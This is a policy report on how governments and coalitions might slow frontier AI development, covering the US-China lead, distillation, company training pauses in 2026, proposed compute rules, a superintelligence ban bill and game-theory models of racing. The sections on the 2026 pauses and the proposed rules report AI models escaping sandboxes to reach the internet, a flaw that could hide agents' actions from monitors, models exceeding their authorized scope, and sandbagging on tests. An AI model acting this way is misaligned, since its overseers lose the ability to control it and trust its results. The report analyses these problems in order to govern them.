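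*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would normally produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation closes roughly half of that lead. The formula for delay gives a similar lead before distillation. A 16-fold advantage is 1.20 powers of ten, or about 12 months of progress if compute grows 5x and algorithms improve 3x a year. But the two countries also differ in other ways, so the missing half could have other causes, including better engineering.

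Distillation would also tend to produce uneven results like Kimi K3's. A follower can collect many of a stronger model's answers to ordinary coding requests, but it gets few examples of advanced hacking if the American company blocks those requests. The Decoder suggests this may explain the model's weakness on cyber tasks. Mowshowitz judged the model "somewhat distilled".

Anthropic claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against distillation and export-control evasion. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies, so this figure needs independent support. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months as restrictions on chips and distillation tighten.

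Slowing down usually shrinks a company's lead, but the risk of theft could reverse this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) argues that American companies are far from being able to keep out the intelligence service of a major state. If a company raced to a much stronger model under these conditions, China could steal it almost at once. If the company slowed down and spent the time on security, it might have a larger lead when it reached that level, provided its security actually improved.

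The reply is also weakened by the fact that a leader that stops training normally keeps selling its existing models, so followers can go on distilling from them. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal for a pause would even require companies to devote all their compute to serving customers. Distillation would help followers until they roughly matched the models on sale. Any stronger models the leader had built but not released would give it some additional protection.

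### How long a lead lasts once the leader stops

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. The estimated lead agrees well with the measured gaps, but the catch-up time is a judgment. The Project offers no calculation for it, and nobody has been able to measure it because no leading country has ever stopped.

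Together, the two figures indicate how much followers depend on the leader. If China is six months behind but would need 12 months to cover the distance, it would be moving at half its usual speed. With a lag of 4 to 8 months, it would be moving at between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed. Scher and colleagues put the catch-up time at around six months, which in effect assumes that China would hardly slow down.

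If the leader pauses, the world frontier stands still until the pause ends or a rival catches up, whichever comes first. If the pause ends first, the leader's remaining lead is the catch-up time minus the length of the pause. For example, if a rival needs 12 months to catch up, a nine-month pause holds the frontier for nine months and leaves the leader about three months ahead.

The margin is the time the follower would still need to catch up if the leader stopped again. The lead measured by benchmarks would be smaller. In the example above, China would have covered three-quarters of a six-month gap, and the lead while both sides were working would be about six weeks.

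| Length of the leader's pause | If the catch-up time is 6 months | If the catch-up time is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Frontier stands still for 3 months; margin of 3 | Frontier stands still for 3 months; margin of 9 |
| 9 months | Frontier stands still for 6 months; follower leads for the last 3 | Frontier stands still for 9 months; margin of 3 |
| 18 months | Frontier stands still for 6 months; follower leads for the last 12 | Frontier stands still for 12 months; follower leads for the last 6 |

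After month 12 of a longer pause, the follower leads, though the frontier may still advance more slowly than before. Suppose China then moved at half the old speed. By the end of an 18-month American pause, the world frontier would have advanced by only three months' worth of normal progress, a delay of 15 months. The frontier would have both slowed and changed hands. The delay would be shorter if China sped up once it was ahead, for example because customers and researchers moved to its companies.

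A government does not have to fix the length of a pause in advance. The AI Futures Project argues that the US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But outsiders usually learn how good a model is only after its release, and a Chinese company could keep its best one private. If catching up takes a year, a cautious government would therefore have to resume well before the year is over.

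Slowing down also uses up a country's lead, so the country can't use the same lead to slow down again later. The essay on slowing AI opposes even a joint slowdown by all the leading companies if it comes too early, because they would have less of their lead left when systems became dangerous. The AI Futures Project's members agree that companies should slow sharply at roughly the level of the Automated Coder, but disagree about whether they should slow sharply now. All of them support moderate restraint now, partly so that governments learn how to impose it on their own companies.

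### Where development can move

**Rival firms.** Rivals would catch up with a company that stops alone much sooner than with a country that does, because a company's nearest competitors are usually in the same country. In the scores Epoch AI published with its open-model comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and the best models listed from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. At 14 points a year, the normal rate since late 2024, those gaps amount to about two to four months, but the scores are uncertain enough that the real gaps could be close to zero.

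Customers can switch as well, which takes revenue from the company that stopped. El Financiero describes a San Francisco start-up, Polsia, that moved most of its work to a model from MiniMax and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. Polsia switched to save money, but another company could switch because its supplier had fallen behind.

If a rule covers only computers inside a country, developers can rent machines in foreign data centers. Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. An American company could try to avoid an American limit by training abroad, unless the law also applied to its operations there.

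The supply of chips limits how much work can move elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China's access to Nvidia's chips depends on export controls. During a short pause, developers could move only to data centers that already exist or are nearly finished.

Few AI researchers have left the US so far. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. But these figures come from a period when the US offered the most exciting work. A long halt would remove that attraction, and salaries might fall too. Researchers could then go to Europe, the Gulf or China, taking unpublished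 methods with them. Qian thinks they would move too slowly to change the frontier during a pause, which is plausible if the pause lasts months.

**Smaller distributed runs.** A limit on large training runs gives developers a reason to divide the work among several sites, each below the limit. The sites have to keep exchanging updates, so training one model this way is slower and harder. These problems are smaller in post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's skills and behavior, because much of it consists of the model attempting many separate tasks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training would take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. A rule that counted only the initial training run would miss most of this compute. A limit on a company's total compute would be harder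 to avoid, because splitting a run doesn't give the company more chips.

### The company pauses of 2026

Two leading companies stopped part of their training in 2026, though no law required it. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which models improve through trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest run to 28 August, six days before the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

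On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Shelving a release keeps a model from the public,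 and from rivals who might distill it, but the company can still train a successor.

Competitors kept releasing models:

- On 12 August, xAI released Grok 4.6, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026).
- On 21 August, DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash, which Bloomberg covered in *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026).
- On 1 September, the day after disclosing its restrictions, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, as 9to5Mac reported in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026).
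- On 22 September, during OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).
- On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

This list does not prove displacement. Companies work on a new model for months before releasing it, so these competitors had almost certainly begun before OpenAI stopped. Proof would require evidence that the pause led them to hire more people, buy more chips or move up their schedules. Anthropic was also restricting some of its own training around the same time, which makes it harder to separate the company that paused from the rivals that carried on.

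The pauses were also too short to visibly affect capability. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if all progress had stopped on those days, the loss would be about one point on Epoch's index. The true loss was probably smaller, since OpenAI said that the first pause "did not halt all research". By comparison, the 90% range for the gap between open and closed models alone is 7 to 11 points.

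A leading company will sometimes stop before its rivals agree to. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. This is evidence against the strongest version of the racing argument, that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. But OpenAI had an immediate security problem to fix and could expect to resume within weeks. A nine-month delay would put a company's customers and position at risk, and nobody has tested whether a company would accept that.

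OpenAI used the second pause for work it could not easily have done while training at full speed. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found further weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organizations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

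## What could one country require of its own AI companies?

OpenAI decided when each of its two pauses in 2026 would end. A government could hold its companies back for longer, and by applying one rule to all of them, it could keep any one company from losing ground to a domestic rival. The most detailed American proposals come from the AI Futures Project, which drafted them in about a week after AI company employees published their July statement on pacing. It calls its four options tentative. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a blunter measure in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

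The Project would introduce its options roughly in order of difficulty. The government would start with a plain pause, then replace it with limits on either research compute or the AI systems researchers use, and eventually cap the risk each company may run. The Project thinks the US government could begin today with almost no preparation, although some options may need an act of Congress.

### A pause that keeps customers served

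The first option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any spare chips idle. Companies would keep their revenue but have no compute available to train a new frontier model.

Inspectors would have to confirm that every chip was either idle or working for an outside customer. They would not have to judge the purpose of any research, because the rule bans all research that uses the company's chips. The ban would also stop much safety research. The Project would like to exempt safety work, but it expects an exemption to make the pause harder to enforce.

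A company could use a pause to prepare for the restart. It might generate training data and store it until the pause ended. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run models with less compute, so that the same chips could support more research afterward.

A full pause holds AI capability at the level companies have reached when it starts. The AI Futures Project treats a pause as a temporary measure until inspectors can supervise a limited return to training, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

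### Fixed shares of compute

The second option lets companies train again with a small part of their compute. The government would require each company to reserve a minimum share of its compute for outside customers and another for safety research that it publishes, for example 70% and 25%. A company could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to nonprofit safety organizations. The remaining 5% could go to making models more capable.

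Auditors inside the companies would check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that purpose. This is hard because a customer can do research on a company's behalf. An outside firm could have a model attempt thousands of problems, grade the answers and send them back as training data. The company could also train on its own records of customers' requests. The Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on any data they retained from serving customers. It thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and giving them legal protection might be enough to enforce the shares if penalties were harsh enough, but it would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee.

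A more basic objection to the safety share is that nobody can reliably separate safety research from capability research. A method for detecting a model's mistakes, for instance, can also help train a model that makes fewer. The Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and a company will always know more than its regulator about what a given piece of research is for.

Its reply is to make companies publish the code and results of all work done with the share of compute reserved for safety, so that auditors can check whether the work was published instead of judging its purpose. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But full publication could make the safety work less useful, since a company would avoid using its best methods in experiments that revealed them. Researchers could ask auditors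 for permission to withhold particular details. The Project would start with a share of about 5%, small enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability, and the government would raise the share once the system was producing more safety than capability.

Publishing capability research removes a company's private advantage but does not prevent the progress. If published safety work makes models more capable, every developer can use it, including Chinese ones. This is a serious drawback for a national rule, and the Project is less keen on publishing *all* AI research without an international agreement. It also suggests the alternative of keeping the safety work private. Auditors would then have to verify the work's purpose and estimate how much the company's main models could gain from it.

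The government would track how fast capability was rising, using a measure such as Epoch AI's index along with some unpublished tests, and adjust the shares accordingly. Companies would have a reason to make their models perform badly on these tests, known as sandbagging. To detect it, auditors could give a model extra training on AI research tasks and see whether hidden ability appeared. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging.

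The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effects of the 70% and 25% shares, starting at the Automated Coder. It assumed that the safety work would add as much to capability as another 5% of compute, which gives capability research the equivalent of 10%. The Project expects fixed shares to add time mostly at relatively low capability levels. It would prefer the extra time to come later, because those stages are more dangerous and the AI systems available then could do more of the safety research.

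A rough calculation suggests that the rule would delay progress by up to about a year. Suppose a company spent half its compute on research and training before the rule and the equivalent of 10% afterward, a fivefold cut. If its compute normally grows 5x a year, the rule returns it to the research compute it had a year earlier. With algorithms also improving 3x a year, smaller training runs alone would cause a delay of about seven months, and slower experiments could eventually raise it to a year. The delay then stops growing because the company's research compute grows along with its total stock of chips. The estimate leaves out AI systems that do research, so it is least reliable from the Automated Coder onward, which is when the Project would apply the rule.

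### Only older models for AI research

The third option restricts which AI systems companies can use in their own research. Companies could train and sell new models, but could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The Project treats this as a substitute for fixed shares, though a government could combine it with a minimum for published safety work.

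An age limit has more effect the faster AI is improving. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest. If progress were three times as fast, the same rule would limit researchers to a model more than 30 points behind. In the AI Futures Project's modeling, the rule therefore allows faster progress than fixed shares do at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. The Project hopes this will attract skeptics, since anyone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up AI research should expect the rule to impose little burden.

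It has two other advantages. A new model could not help design its successor for nine months, which would delay when AI systems could sabotage research or give the next model their own goals. The public would get to use a model before the company's researchers did, whereas companies can now work with their strongest systems in private.

Inspectors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The Project thinks they could learn to do this with practice, but companies could disguise the research. If the rule exempted testing, monitoring or safety work, a company could describe capability research as one of those. Its engineers could also put research questions to the newest model through an ordinary customer account. The rule would have to define when a model has finished training, since companies keep updating their models after release and might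 present a substantially new system as a small revision of an old one. The Project would prefer to keep the exemptions but would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse.

### A ceiling on catastrophic risk

The fourth option, which the Project considers the best if a government can carry it out well, limits risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk that each company's planned work would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and would forbid any company from exceeding a set level of risk, such as 1% a month.

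A company could then choose how to stay under the ceiling. It might use safer algorithms that needed ten times as much compute, or spend more on monitoring its AI systems. If it caught a model trying to pass on its goals to a successor, it could withdraw that model without stopping all its other work. When it had strong evidence that the next step was safe, it could go ahead. A ceiling would therefore, in principle, slow progress most at the highest capability levels, where the other options can be too weak.

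The Project gives a numerical example for the period between the Automated Coder and an AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. It supposes that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that the ceiling could reduce the risk to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. These figures are illustrative judgments, and the Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast the transition would be and how hard alignment is.

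If each company runs the same independent risk p every month, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)^(companies × months).

With three companies, 18 months and a monthly risk of 1% per company, the total risk is 42%, close to the Project's 40%. But slowing down also makes the transition longer, so the risk accumulates over more months. The table shows what happens if a slowdown adds a year.

| Average monthly risk per company | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 30 months |
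|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 90% |
| 1% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 24% | 36% |

Holding the total risk to 40% over 30 months would require an average monthly risk of just under 0.6%. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, or a company could comply every month and still accumulate an enormous risk. The Project would also let the riskiest months exceed the 1% average, because the early stages may be safer than the later ones.

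Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, which is almost 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, but thinks companies might find even 1% extremely difficult to achieve when AI is improving so quickly.

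Much of the case against this option concerns the assessors. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI takeover, so a company can press assessors to accept a lower estimate. A government could also pressure them in order to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favored. Outsiders would struggle to prove bias because honest experts also disagree. Fixed shares of compute are less open to this kind of abuse because they apply equally to every company and false reports about chip use are easier to expose.

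The Project accepts these objections. It proposes using several assessors and leaving this option until last, when the government has had time to prepare. Besides hiring people, the government will need a way to produce the monthly numerical risk estimates this rule would require, which METR's existing assessments of AI companies don't include. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. If the test is that a billion people have died, governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier test, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centers, is more useful but harder to agree on.

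### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill in Congress would stop development of advanced AI systems before the detailed rules were written. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced AI system, and companies could not deploy any they had not already released.

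The pause has no fixed length. A president who supported it could extend it for years by leaving posts in the department empty, and one who opposed it could end it early by issuing weak rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a covered system and get final approval before releasing it, which is a form of licensing.

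The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but its scope has shifted. An early summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The sponsors' later announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

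Companies would probably run into the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" before its ban on superintelligence itself. Roll Call says these characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, or keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Read literally, these tests would cover some existing models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and AI companies already use their models to speed up research. Unless the final law sets a threshold for each ability, the ban on precursors could restrict far more than a ban on superintelligence.

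This breadth is partly deliberate. Casar explains in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The AI Futures Project's age limit addresses the same danger by making companies wait before they use a new model in research.

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Courts could also dissolve a company that broke the law, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

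Some opponents of a mandatory American pause, including people in the tech industry, want an international agreement first. Casar responded that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. His response supports binding rules but leaves open what would happen if China continued. To address that problem, the bill would make the government pursue international agreements and use export controls. If neither worked, an American pause could hold the world frontier in place only until China caught up, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take about a year.

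Some AI company employees support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Congress in which it was introduced. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach.

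Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The new Democratic majorities may be more receptive, but Trump could still veto them. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, according to The Standard.

Other bills would allow a narrower kind of pause. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Democratic Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government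 has put safeguards in place. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act causes no delay until the secretary uses it, and a secretary who doubted the danger could decline to do so.

### Which models the threshold would catch

A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover models from several years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Meta reports using about 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1. If training compute has kept growing at its normal rate, the leading companies' newest models should be well above the threshold, although the companies seldom publish the figures. DeepSeek-R1 is below the threshold, even though it is better at mathematics and programming than the original GPT-4.

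The threshold would therefore cover some weak older systems and miss some stronger, more efficient ones. Because the pause also forbids fine-tuning, a university group that adapted the largest Llama 3.1 model for medical research might break the law, while a company could legally train a more capable model with 9 × 10^24 operations. The secretary could fix some of this by changing the threshold, but only if the department kept up with improvements in methods.

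To enforce the pause, inspectors would have to count the operations used to train each model, including any later training. A company could train many models just below the limit, or use a large existing model to generate training data for smaller ones. It could also continue most experiments, since Barnett found that many innovations need only a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. The AI Futures Project's pause would stop these experiments too, because it covers all of a company's compute. That makes it the stricter way to slow the frontier, although its penalties don't include dissolving a company.

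### When a pause should start

Sanders and Casar want the pause to begin as soon as their bill becomes law. They point to incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' systems without permission. Sanders argues that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products.

The AI Futures Project would instead begin a sharp slowdown when AI reaches a certain level of capability, at about the Automated Coder milestone. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and those who expect it soon have more reason to favor slowing sharply today.

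Starting early mainly delays the Automated Coder and adds less time after it. That is worthwhile if much of the danger comes before that point, but not if most of it comes later. Starting early may also use up some of the American lead over China.

But a government that plans to wait may never act. It could change its mind, or officials could still be arguing over whether the milestone had arrived when companies were well past it. An early, milder rule would set a precedent and give auditors practice. The Project therefore recommends starting now with a trial in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their compute to published safety research, and deciding in advance who the auditors would be and what they could see.

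If the Automated Coder arrives in 2027 or 2028, the decision to order the slowdown will fall to Trump, who told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

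## Could a group of allied states cap compute together?

A rule that applied only in the United States would leave companies free to train in allied countries. Under a coalition cap, a group of states would agree on one compute limit, enforce it on every developer in their territory, and refuse to sell chips to states that stayed out.

The coalition could limit the compute of a single training run, the total compute that one company uses, or the number of AI chips that factories make. A per-run limit affects the fewest people but is the easiest to get around. A production limit is harder to evade because it reduces the supply of chips, but it raises the price of computing for universities, hospitals and everyone else who uses AI.

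*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a cap for the whole world, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A cap among allies needs fewer signatures, so it could start sooner, but it has to deal with the countries it leaves out.

### Who controls the supply of chips

Epoch AI estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, puts the European Union's share below 5%. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not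 counting smuggled chips.

America's allies have more power over new chips, because they control steps in production that the United States cannot quickly replace.

| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
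| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total AI compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. China could not soon replace lost imports. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

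### With the United States or without it

A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could limit both existing chips and new ones. If China stayed out, the American lead would determine how strict the cap could be. By a simple calculation, halving compute growth for two years would delay the coalition's progress by about five to seven months, roughly the size of the measured lead. China could catch up by the end of the two years, unless it also slowed down because it lacked chips and stronger models to copy.

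Most detailed plans for a cap, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, therefore aim to cover more than allied states. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a simpler measure, a pause in the production of new AI chips. Only dozens of advanced factories would have to stop, and rival states could confirm that they had from satellite images and electricity use. As a last resort, one state might impose the pause alone.

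They suggest that a joint compute cap could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without any limits on research. A simple calculation gives a much shorter delay. If training compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving 3x a year, a milestone two years away would arrive in about five years. For the delay to last decades, a lack of chips would also have to slow algorithmic progress drastically, or the milestone would have to be far away to begin with.

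A production pause would also take time to affect the leading developers. The world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and the leading developers use less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By outbidding other users, they could at least double their compute, enough for about five months of growth at the normal rate. A long enough pause would shrink the stock, since data centers replace their chips every three to six years.

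Other proposals leave out the superpowers at first and rely on middle powers, meaning countries with some economic weight but little chance of winning the AI race. The AI safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI designed an agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would restrict AI hardware exports to non-members and AI service imports from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would escalate to sanctions, embargoes and, in extreme cases, force justified as self-defense.

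This coalition could not restrict the chips already in the United States, but it could restrict new ones if the right countries joined. Because each production step depends on the one before it, a single determined supplier might be enough, though it would face all the retaliation. Taiwan could cut off finished chips at once, but it depends on the United States for its defense. The Netherlands could stop sales of ASML's machines, but TSMC would keep the ones it has, so chip output would stop growing rather than fall.

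In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the Conjecture and ControlAI plan for being honest about what it would take to coerce a superpower, but thinks governments will never accept it. He argues that members would gain a lot by defecting and that the plan includes no way to back down. He agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks they might use it anyway if AI damaged their economies or security badly enough.

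The record of chip controls supports his doubts. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American rules drew Japan and the Netherlands, against their will, into restricting sales to China. Both countries still resist parts of those restrictions. Under a middle-power cap, they would have to give up sales to American companies too. Forethought, a research group, instead advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and to keep their leverage by building up industries such as robotics and semiconductors.

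### Checking that members comply

The coalition would need to know where the chips are, who uses them and for what. Manufacturers could report every shipment to a registry, and inspectors could compare the registry with what they find in data centers. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to either step. They think that gathering chips into a few declared data centers would be harder, and that chips that report their own location or enforce limits themselves are far from ready.

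A cap on each company's total compute would also depend on reports from cloud providers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A regulator could add up the providers' reports to find each developer's total. The total is harder to find for Google and Meta, which own huge numbers of chips and divide them internally between AI development and other work.

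In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose requiring sellers to check the identity of anyone buying large amounts of compute, as banks do with their customers. They also propose chips that stop working without a license, though they concede that such hardware needs more development.

A registry started now would miss chips that have already been smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. At typical efficiency, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 H100s for three months, so 660,000 would be enough for about 200 such runs at once.

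### Ways around the cap

Several small sites could together carry out a large project. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty allows in an unmonitored facility could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so a single site would need five years to reach 10^24, where the draft's ban begins. Twenty sites working together could reach it in three months, if they exchanged updates without losing much time. To detect this, inspectors would have to discover that the sites belonged to one project.

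A company could evade a cap on its total compute by splitting into several nominally independent firms that each train a model and share the results. Regulators would therefore have to add together the compute of firms under common control and watch for contracts that have the same effect.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change the Act's thresholds without full parliamentary approval. A coalition would need a similar procedure, or any member could block a reduction that hurt its own companies.

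Developers could also use more compute for inference by letting a model work longer on each problem, and a limit on training runs would not prevent this. A limit on total compute would, but it would also restrict service to customers, and exempting that service would again let companies disguise research as customer work. A production cap avoids the dispute over what counts as customer work because it limits all uses together.

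### When a state might stop out of self-interest

A cap is much easier to maintain if its members want to comply. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that a state could have a selfish reason to stop racing toward superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. Losing control of a superintelligence costs both states C, measured against the value of a safe win. A winner that paused always avoids this catastrophe. A winner that raced avoids it with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. The expected payoff to state i against state j is

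P(i wins) · [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) · [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

A state's chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states, how uncertain the technology is, and which states race. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and the uncertainty parameter σ is 0.1. Each state wins half the time if both race or both pause, but a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. If C is 3, the payoff from racing alone is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. The table gives the payoffs for three values of C.

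| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. When C is 3, each state does best by doing what the other does. When C is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races. The incentives change at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9. Between those values, verification could decide the outcome, because each state is willing to pause if it can be sure that the other has.

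If one state is ahead, the follower is harder to persuade to join a mutual pause. With a capability gap of 0.1 on the model's scale, the leader will join once C exceeds 0.4, but the follower will join only once C exceeds 2.8. An American-led coalition that wanted China to join would face this problem.

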